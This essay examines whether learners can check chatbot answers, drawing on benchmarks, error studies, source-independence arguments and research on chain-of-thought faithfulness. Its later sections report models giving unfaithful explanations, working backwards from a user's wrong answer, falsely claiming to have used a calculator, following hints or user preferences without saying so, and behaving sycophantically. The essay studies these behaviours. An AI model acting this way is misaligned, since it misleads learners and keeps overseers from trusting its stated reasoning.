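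Historians can't rerun the Battle of Hastings, so they check its date by comparing accounts written soon afterwards and asking whether the writers copied from one another. The accounts agree well enough that the date has long been settled. The story that King Harold died from an arrow in the eye is less secure. The Bayeux Tapestry, an embroidery from the decades after the battle, shows a man grasping an arrow near Harold's name, but historians disagree about whether the man is Harold and how much later repairs changed the picture. A pupil who checks a chatbot's confident account of the arrow will find that historians dispute it, which is also useful to know. Explanations of why Harold lost are even further from direct evidence, since historians can agree on every event and still weigh the causes differently.

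In literature, quotations are quicker to check than interpretations. A pupil can expose an invented quotation from *Hamlet* in seconds by searching the text. The interpretation that Hamlet delays because he doubts the ghost has support at the end of Act 2, where he fears that the ghost may be a devil and plans a performance to test the king's guilt. The king's reaction in Act 3 convinces him. But when Hamlet then finds the king praying, he doesn't kill him, saying that a man who died praying would go to heaven. Doubt about the ghost therefore can't explain the whole delay. Rereading can weaken an interpretation in this way, but it usually leaves several plausible ones, which critics have argued over for centuries. For most such claims, a teacher or a model has no settled answer to transmit.

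## Whether learners and schools can do the checking

A specialist can check Claude's five-page proof by reading it, and a class with copper and hydrochloric acid can see whether bubbles form. A pupil alone with a chatbot often has neither the training nor the equipment for such checks. This is the main objection to the argument that people can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. Somebody can check almost anything in a school textbook, but that doesn't help a pupil who can't or doesn't check it.

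The pupils who most need to check a chatbot's answer may be the least likely to do so. If the answer wrongly attributed summer to Earth being closest to the Sun, it would match what many of them already believed, and nothing would prompt them to look it up.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism Durán and Formanek adapted for simulations, described the pupil's problem in a 2001 paper on which experts to trust. A novice hears two experts disagree and doesn't know enough to judge between them. Some of what experts say is exoteric, meaning the novice can tell whether it is true, and the rest is esoteric, meaning only specialists can. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people who assess experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases,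 and their track records.

Novices can't assess premises that require expertise, however many arguments a chatbot gives them. They usually have to rely on indirect signs, such as how readily an expert answers objections. Goldman was wary of these signs because a skilled debater can seem better informed than an expert who debates poorly. The problem is worse with a model because it writes fluently about everything. The review *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) notes that fluent output can be most persuasive when learners know the least.

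A good explanation is also weak evidence that a model's answer works. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The models often chose settings that worked but gave the wrong reason, so their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. When they tuned the training settings of a machine-learning system, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their success rate was 30 points lower than their rate of correct explanations. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. Two technical tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a novice can't infer how well a model solves a problem from how well it explains it, or the reverse.

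Agreement among several chatbots is easy to obtain, but it is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they share training texts. The closest thing a chatbot has to a teaching certificate is a published test of its accuracy. Few pupils will read one, but a teacher could read it for them.

A novice can judge a human expert's bias by asking who pays them. A chatbot's developer profits when people keep using it, and training rewards answers that people like, which encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, which changed more of the novices' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. A pupil who uses only one chatbot has nothing to compare it with and may simply find it agreeable.

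Track records are the most promising of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. He pointed out that a statement novices can't check now may become one they can check later. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can go outside on the day and look. Similarly, a pupil can test a chatbot on exercises with answers at the back of the book. But a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten would still answer twenty exercises in a row correctly about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A pupil's own record is too short to rule out errors that are rare but not negligible.

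### How often models are wrong about school subjects

Researchers can compile longer records. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tests nine open-weight models on 2,228 questions based on US science standards. The best model answered 98 per cent correctly at the first attempt. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8b, scored 80 per cent on the middle-school questions and 78 per cent on the high-school ones. In the area of the middle-school standards that includes the seasons, it scored 70 per cent even when the researchers took the majority answer from three attempts. OSS 120b, the best model overall, scored 100 per cent in that area. A school that runs a small model on its own computers to protect pupils' privacy therefore needs to choose it carefully.

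These figures may overstate the models' ability. A model wrote the questions, three models, including OSS 120b, vetted them, and one of the three also marked the answers. The researchers dropped any question the three disagreed on. On the other hand, the benchmark left out the leading commercial models, which tend to be stronger.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) did include them. It tested thirteen models on 200 problems in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, and accuracy ranged from 64.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 97 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. About half the problems came from textbooks and the rest were new. The median model did only 1.8 percentage points better on the textbook problems, so the high scores can't come mainly from memorised solutions. A model's release date was a poor guide to its accuracy, as models released in July 2026 alone scored from 64.5 to 95.5 per cent.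 *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that performance also depended on the task. Models solved nearly all of a course's Python assignments, but earlier models did worse on its harder game-theory questions.

The models that solved most statics problems were not necessarily the best at assessing students' work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams and found errors in 7 per cent of them. Most of the errors were in feedback on incorrect answers, about 11 per cent of which contained an error, compared with 2.6 per cent of the feedback on correct answers. In 30 cases the model misread the scale of a variable in a regression and gave the student wrong information about the result. The errors were concentrated in certain tasks, and 13 of the 38 tasks had none.

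A pupil can also reach a right answer by a wrong method. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the threes in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested whether models notice such flawed reasoning in real answers from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. A more capable model missed fewer cases, but even with the best one, a teacher who followed up its warnings would find that about four in five were false.

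In everyday use, teachers' chatbots skip teaching steps more often than they give wrong content. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations that adults, mainly students, held with 35 chatbots set up by college and university teachers. A model labelled the faults, after the researchers had tested its labels against their own on 45 conversations. It labelled 10.1 per cent of conversations as containing incorrect content and 53.8 per cent as skipping a teaching step. The first figure counts whole conversations, so it is not directly comparable with 2 errors per 100. The median conversation had seven messages, three or four of them from the chatbot, which suggests an error in roughly 3 per cent of replies.

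Developers can reduce these errors to some extent. When Liu and colleagues gave the chatbots additional instructions, including to base claims on evidence and check their reasoning, the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3 to 2.1 per cent. The 200 students in that trial were playing a role rather than studying for their own courses.

### Errors planted in lessons

An error rate of 2 or 3 per cent would hardly matter if learners caught most errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether they do by programming a statistics chatbot to make particular factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants were college students and adult learners, who could use an online textbook and a search engine while they worked. A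 button under every response let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

On average, participants had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those whose chatbot made none. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest that most did not notice. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The planted errors also concerned the topics the problems tested, and an ordinary chatbot that makes occasional errors would do much less harm.

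The participants' reasons for not checking fit Goldman's account of the novice. Some looked an answer up only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work for people who have no beliefs about the subject or mistaken ones. Others were new to the subject and assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found the same pattern in information searches. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more and thought they knew the topic were less likely to end up with the right answer.

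In a second experiment, reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to mathematics feedback that was entirely correct, half wrong or entirely wrong, or to no feedback. Learners who received only wrong feedback still improved, and by more than those who received none, which seems at first to contradict the first experiment. The researchers think these learners spotted the errors and so worked harder. The half-wrong feedback, however, produced no significant improvement. Constant errors are easy to notice, but a pupil using a chatbot that is right 98 times in 100 has little reason to suspect the other two answers. Steinbach and colleagues also found that learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback.

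Expertise is of limited help in checking AI output. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees correctly judged whether AI output contained errors 55 per cent of the time, and only 44 per cent in complex cases. The students surveyed for the paper mostly complained of invented references and facts. The paper suggests that flawed reasoning may be just as real a problem but harder to see.

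Chatbot design can make errors somewhat easier to catch. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners caught more logical errors when the chatbot's answers were shorter, though they consulted other sources no more often. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. This is unsurprising, because learners can't use a warning on every answer to decide which answers to check. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* proposes training students instead. They would repeatedly see output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong or right for the wrong reason, and would use tests and documentation to determine which it is.

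### Following the links

Early chatbots often invented the references that made their answers look easy to check. William Walters and Esther Wilder reported in 2023 that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were invented. Chatbots that search the web largely avoid this problem because they link to pages they have retrieved, but those pages may not support the answer. In the same year, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that about a quarter of the citations from four such chatbots did not support the sentence they accompanied.

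In the largest recent study, journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the results in October 2025. According to the EBU (2025), 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. The full report by the EBU and BBC shows that Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with fewer than 25 per cent for each of the others. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in a study of February 2025 to 37 per cent in the later one, according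 to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

News is very unlike stabilised knowledge because its facts change daily and a model's training texts are soon out of date. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would state the tilt of Earth's axis. The sourcing figure is more relevant to schools, since a chatbot can misattribute an old fact as easily as a new one. A pupil who follows a link and finds nothing useful still learns that the answer needs another check.

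The greater danger is that the pupil never clicks the links. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data. Some saw citations, some saw the computer code behind the statements and some saw neither. People tended to rate statements as more accurate when they came with citations. If links reassure readers who don't follow them, the links can make a wrong answer harder to catch.

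Searching can even introduce errors. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) chose questions in psychology, economics and health that five current models reliably answered correctly. When given a document arguing for a wrong answer, the models switched to that answer in most cases, and only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. When the false documents came as part of realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A chatbot that finds a convincing but mistaken web page may therefore abandon a correct answer and cite the page without telling the pupil about the conflict.

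GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Luo and colleagues used documents that a model wrote to be persuasive, so the results show what can happen with a bad page, but not how often pupils' questions lead to one.

### When a second source is independent

Checking a chatbot against a second source only works if that source is independent, and a source at a different web address may not be. Goldman's paper uses probability to show why independence matters. Suppose a pupil gives a claim even odds of being true. One source asserts it, and that source would do so 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false. This multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two figures, raising them to 9 to 1. If a second source of the same quality reaches the same conclusion separately, the odds become 81 to 1.

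If the second source merely copies the first, it is certain to repeat any claim the first has asserted, whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Goldman called such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

A second source is a useful check only if it wouldn't repeat the first one's mistake. A textbook printed in 2015 can't have copied from a chatbot, so it will expose an error that arose from the chatbot's random choice of words. But the chatbot may have learned from that textbook or from others like it. If the book is wrong, as medical books once were about the cause of ulcers, the chatbot may repeat the error, and comparing the two won't reveal it. A pupil who takes a measurement with a stick and its shadow avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on what the books say.

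Official guidance, such as that of the French agricultural research institute INRAE, tells users to cross-check what a model produces. In *Peut-on utiliser les IA génératives (IAg) dans l'enseignement supérieur et la recherche ?*, Florence Maraninchi (2026), a computer scientist in Grenoble who opposes the use of generative AI in universities, asks how anyone can do this once the web no longer offers many separate accounts of the same thing. Maraninchi fears that these independent sources are disappearing. AI text may crowd them out, private companies may restrict access to the sites where people used to write them, search engines may hide them behind AI summaries, and malicious actors may plant false ones for models to find.

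Some evidence supports the first of these fears. In 2024 Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran detectors on new English Wikipedia articles and flagged about 5 per cent as AI-generated. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite put the share at roughly half of newly published English-language web articles, but at only 14 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, and both estimates are old for such a fast-moving trend. Still, they suggest that a pupil who searches the web is much less exposed to AI text than the total volume implies. The argument also doesn't apply to printed books, older pages or experiments, so it is a reason to choose sources with care but doesn't show that cross-checking is already hopeless.

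The effect of copying is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of errors the pupil notices unaided, and *c* the share of the remaining errors that a second source exposes. Out of 100 answers, the number of errors that survive is

100 × *e* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*)

If a model makes 2 errors per 100 answers and a pupil catches 15 per cent of them, 1.7 remain. Checking an independent source that exposes 80 per cent of those leaves 0.34, or about one error in 300 answers. Checking a source copied from the model exposes none, so all 1.7 remain. If half the pages a pupil might open are copies and the pupil opens one at random, the share of remaining errors exposed (*c*) falls to 40 per cent, leaving 1.02 errors per 100 answers.

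The 2 per cent comes from science questions, the 15 per cent from adults learning statistics, and the 80 per cent is an assumption, so the results are only illustrative. They also depend on the pupil looking up every answer. A pupil who looks up one in ten, even in a perfectly independent source, still has 1.56 errors. At present, pupils' reluctance to check probably lets more errors through than copying does.

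### Who checks a textbook

Pupils rarely check their textbooks either. They rely on authors who consult the research, reviewers who read the drafts, and teachers who notice errors when they use the book in class. The work of checking a chatbot could be divided in the same way. This would be useful even if it missed some errors, as textbook checking does. In 2001 a team led by the physicist John Hubisz reported on twelve science textbooks used in American middle schools and listed about 500 pages of errors, including a map that showed the equator passing through the southern United States.

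Chatbots are harder to review than textbooks because a chatbot writes a new text for each pupil, and often nobody else sees it. Thousands of pupils read the same textbook, so a single review serves them all, and when one teacher finds an error such as a misplaced equator, the publisher can correct it for everyone.

One solution is to have a person read every message before the pupil does. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and Eedi, reports a trial of this kind with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Some pupils who got a question wrong had an online chat in which LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted the tutor's messages. Seventeen qualified teachers supervised the chats and could approve, edit or replace each draft.

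The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 per cent including those in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They most often intervened because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of the drafts. Pupils in these chats did at least as well afterwards as those taught by a human tutor without LearnLM.

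The 0.1 per cent error rate is probably too low, because the reviewers appear to have looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. They would not have counted mistakes in the drafts that tutors approved, and a person who approves three messages out of four may well miss a few. The task was also unusually easy, because the platform gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer along with each question. A chatbot doesn't have that explanation when a pupil types a question at home. Even so, the gap between 0.1 per cent and the 7 per cent found in feedback on statistics exams suggests that good preparation makes a large difference.

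The education company No More Marking accepts that the error rate is low but points out that the errors add up. A pupil who exchanged about 50 messages with such a tutor in every mathematics lesson might see 12 errors a year. Supervisors in the trial removed the errors they found, so the results don't show how those errors would affect unsupervised pupils.

Some educators think that handing the checking to institutions misses the point of education. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025) draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who held that people become intellectually free by verifying claims for themselves, whatever the rank of the person making them. It calls for students to question AI outputs and compare them with other sources, with teachers working alongside them. This is an attractive aim for a course, but Li and colleagues' participants had a textbook, a search engine and a cash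 incentive, and they still missed most errors. Students can practise verification on material a teacher has already checked, where a missed error does no lasting harm.

Few schools could pay someone to read every message, but schools can test a chatbot on the topics they teach before pupils use it. Suppose a science department reads 150 randomly chosen answers about the seasons and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 2 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5 per cent, so the department can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2 per cent. Several schools could share the work, but they would have to repeat it for each topic and whenever the developer replaced the model.

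## The reasons a model writes down and the process behind its answer

A pupil who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask for an explanation and will nearly always get one. The explanation may be a good argument, which gives anyone who follows it a reason to believe the answer. It may also be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the other. For example, teachers sometimes mark perfect working that a pupil copied from a friend, which proves the answer but doesn't describe how the pupil got it.

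### Good arguments and faithful ones

An explanation can have both qualities, only one, or neither. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activations that they identify with particular concepts, and traced how the features affected one another.

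One problem required the square root of 0.64. The model's written reasoning gave 0.8, and its internal features showed it computing the square root of 64, which is 8. The written explanation was both correct and faithful. The model still arrived at 8 when the researchers added various suggested answers to the question.

Another problem required Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. The model can't work out that cosine without a calculator. The user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the features showed that it got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. A calculator gives about 0.755 in radians and 0.921 in degrees, so the argument was bad. It was also unfaithful, because it presented a number derived from the user's answer as a step towards that answer.

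A faithful explanation can also be a bad argument. Suppose someone asks a multiple-choice question and adds that a professor favours option B, which is wrong. A model that chooses B and cites the professor's expertise gives a poor reason, but it reveals what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 2,037 answers that matched a wrong suggestion of this kind. In 58.8 per cent of them, the model mentioned the professor in both its written reasoning and its final answer. Naming one influence doesn't describe the whole process, but it gives the reader reason to doubt the answer.

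### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known example of a good argument that is not faithful is about an addition problem. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which nobody had programmed to add, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. The features showed two paths working in parallel, rather than a memorised sum or the method that schools teach.

1. One path estimated the size of the result. Features for numbers of roughly the right size combined to indicate a sum near 92.
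2. The other path computed the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 indicated a result ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The path for the last digit works like the addition table that children memorize. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The answer is 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the original feature was helping to produce the answer.

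The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They found no sign of this procedure inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide and so developed its own method. The researchers' technique captures only part of the computation, so they can't rule out that it missed some carrying.

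The model's explanation misdescribes how the model got its answer, but the arithmetic in it is correct. Fifteen ones make one ten and five ones, so carrying the 1 is justified even if the model didn't do it, and a pupil who learns the method can use it to add any two whole numbers. The pupil can also check the result by subtracting 59 from 95. A teacher's explanation can be unfaithful in the same harmless way. A teacher who memorized 7 × 8 = 56 as a child may explain it to a class as twice 28, despite not having worked it out that way.

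A faithful explanation might even have been a worse lesson for a beginner. The model's method works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and it doesn't show why the digits come out as they do. The method would be more useful as a check. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 and gets 85 can see from the estimate 36 + 60 = 96 that this is too low.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

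Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. When a model writes its reasoning first, each new token depends on the steps already written, so those steps can help produce the answer. But the network does a great deal of calculation for every token, and the written steps may leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers test for such omissions with hints.

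1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example C.
2. They ask the question again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, they look for the hint in the written reasoning.

The change suggests that the hint mattered. If the written reasoning supports B without any mention of the professor, it leaves out an influence on the answer. Some answers also change because tokens are sampled at random, so researchers need repeated trials or a comparison without hints to estimate how often the hint caused the change.

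Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow hints without mentioning them. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they found that the models' reasoning was faithful only 25 per cent of the time for some types of hint.

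Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and a leaked answer key. Because chatbots often show only the final answer, Young searched the written reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 10,506 cases where the model's answer matched a wrong hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4 per cent of the time, in both places 32.4 per cent and in neither 11.8 per cent. The 55.4 per cent figure varied greatly between models.

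| Model | Answers matching a wrong hint | Hint in the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

Searching for words is a crude method because a model can use search terms such as "source" and "pattern" without referring to a hint, or refer to a hint in other words. Young also counted every answer that matched a wrong hint, including any that the model would have given without the hint. In related work, Young found that the choice of scoring method alone could change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the difference between reasoning and answers is too large to dismiss. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final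 answers contained a word connected with the hint.

A model can also receive hints that nobody intended to give. For example, a chatbot that can read a pupil's old messages may find signs of the pupil's political views. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested 15 open-weight models on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They placed hints about the user's preference either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently retrieved, such as emails. They stated the preference outright in some cases and only implied it in others.

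The researchers wanted to know whether the written reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is more than mentioning the preference. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that follow it without any record is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *V*)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision for 60 per cent of those, 20 of every 100 answers follow the preference with no record of the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from retrieved material, with a gap in *V* that ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

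Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated answers for signs that they had followed a preference. Given one answer that had and one that had not, it would have rated them in the right order about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Including the written reasoning with the answer improved this by at most 2 percentage points.

Each preference had two sides, so some answers probably matched the user's side by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record. Answers matched somewhat less often when the preference came from retrieved material. If a larger share of those matches were coincidences, that could explain part of the gap. A model marked all the answers and reasoning. A second model repeated the marking and found more recorded decisions for every model tested, but it confirmed the main pattern.

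Written reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers in which a model took a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. People confirmed such steps on 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. When asked in a separate chat to check its own answers for illogical steps, each model found one in every confirmed case. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also reported illogical steps on 40 of the other 56 questions, so it was a poor judge of which answers were sound.

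### Problems that require written steps

Leaving something out is less serious than stating something false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends written reasoning partly on this ground and finds that incompleteness explains some of the unfaithfulness that hint tests report. No short explanation can list everything that happens in a network with billions of parameters. But leaving out a hint that decided the answer can mislead a reader as badly as a false statement would.

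A stronger defence is that most hint tests are too easy. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out, whatever its written reasoning contains. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues gave models hints that took several steps to use. The models could hardly use them without writing out the steps, which revealed the hints to readers. The same pattern appeared in later tests of models from several companies. Some models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but undisclosed use of complex hints fell close to chance.

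The research organisation METR drew a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. METR recommends treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, not as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can leave out a great deal and still show how someone solved a hard problem, because they needed those notes to solve it.

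Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step affects the answer. They stopped a model after each step and had it continue 50 times, counting how often it reached the final answer it had originally given. The advantage of a step is the resulting change in probability:

advantage = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

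In one geometry problem, the model suggested that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, but this did not change its probability of reaching its answer. It later suggested that the mistake might be in the coordinates of point A, which exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues found such influential steps in almost every response to hard competition problems, but less often in responses to easier ones, where the model was often already likely to reach its answer before it wrote the first step.

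A step with no advantage can still be necessary to the argument. If a model would work out the same subtotal every time, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, even though the answer depends on the subtotal. Advantage therefore identifies the steps where the result was in doubt, which aren't necessarily the steps a pupil needs to understand.

Du and colleagues also used this measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave a small Qwen model 100 stories about personal conflicts in which readers strongly agreed that the writer had behaved badly. When the researchers suggested the opposite, the share of the model's verdicts that favoured the writer rose from 37 to 95 per cent, and the share of responses with at least one influential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the suggestion had usually settled the verdict before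 it did so.

Other models that read the reasoning were poor at identifying which steps influenced the final answer, especially when it was correct. A pupil is unlikely to do better. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when a problem is hard for the model, but its wording doesn't reliably show which steps mattered.

### Whether a model can report on its own activations

Models' explanations might deserve more trust if models could observe their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether they can by inserting concepts into models' activations and asking the models whether they noticed.

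To obtain a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when a model received the request "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. In symbols, the concept is

**v** = **a**(bread) − average of **a**(other words)

where **a** stands for the activations at a particular layer. In the next conversation, Lindsey told the model that he might insert a thought, and asked whether it detected one. While the model answered, he added a multiple of **v** to its activations. A success required the model to report an inserted thought before it mentioned the concept, and then to identify the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have written the word "bread" first and inferred from its own text that something was odd.

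The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, neither reported an inserted thought. Lindsey also checked whether the inserted concepts made the models more likely to answer yes in general, and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested that it had recognised the concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

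In another experiment, Lindsey gave a model a sentence and put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked about the word, the model normally answered that it was an accident. But if he had inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to answer that it had meant to write the word, and it invented a reason. The people in Petter Johansson's experiment similarly justified choosing a photograph they had not chosen. The model's answer about the word depended on its internal state, which is a kind of introspection, but its explanation was made up.

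In the later paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues again found moderate detection rates and no false reports across many wordings of the question. They attribute the ability mostly to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Other researchers repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open-weight models and found that the models often detected that something was wrong without being able to identify it. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

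Anthropic's summary of a July 2026 paper, in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes Claude as having a small set of representations it can report on "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". If addition is part of that automatic processing, that would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method it had not used. Detecting an inserted concept is very different from describing how a calculation was done, so these results give a pupil little reason to take a model's explanation as a report of its process.

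### Reasoning that models do not write down

The defence of written reasoning on hard problems depends on models needing to write in order to solve them, and they need to do so less and less. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, estimates how long people typically take over tasks that a model gets right half the time without any written reasoning. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it has roughly doubled every year since 2019.

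Many school exercises take less than three minutes. A model may be able to answer them without written steps, so any steps it writes could be mainly for the reader. The trend describes what models can do, not what they do in every conversation, since developers can still train them to write out their working. But if the horizon keeps doubling, models will need to write out their reasoning for fewer and fewer school problems.

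### When unfaithfulness harms a learner

An unfaithful explanation does no harm when it contains everything the pupil needs, as the one about carrying does. Chacón Sartori argues that a model should get credit for understanding only if it acts because of the reasons it gives (a "basing relation" between explanation and action). Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 fails that test. But for the pupil to know the answer, the pupil's own belief must be based on the reasons, and a pupil who follows the carrying can meet that condition even though the model did not.

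An explanation can also include claims about the process behind the answer, and then unfaithfulness matters. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to compute the cosine of 23423 without a suggested answer, it sometimes wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. A pupil might reasonably trust a number more because it came from a calculator. Similarly, a chatbot's claim to have checked a date in three encyclopedias is evidence for the date only if it did so.

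A tendency to please the user can do more damage. Suppose a pupil solves 2*x* + 7 = 19 by adding 7 instead of subtracting it, gets *x* = 13, and asks a chatbot to confirm the answer. The model could work backwards from 13, as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from 4, and produce convincing steps that lead there. The pupil can still find the mistake by putting 13 into the equation, which gives 33 instead of 19. An interpretation of *Hamlet* can't be checked this way, and if a pupil asks whether one is right, the model may argue well that it is while being influenced more by the question than by the play.

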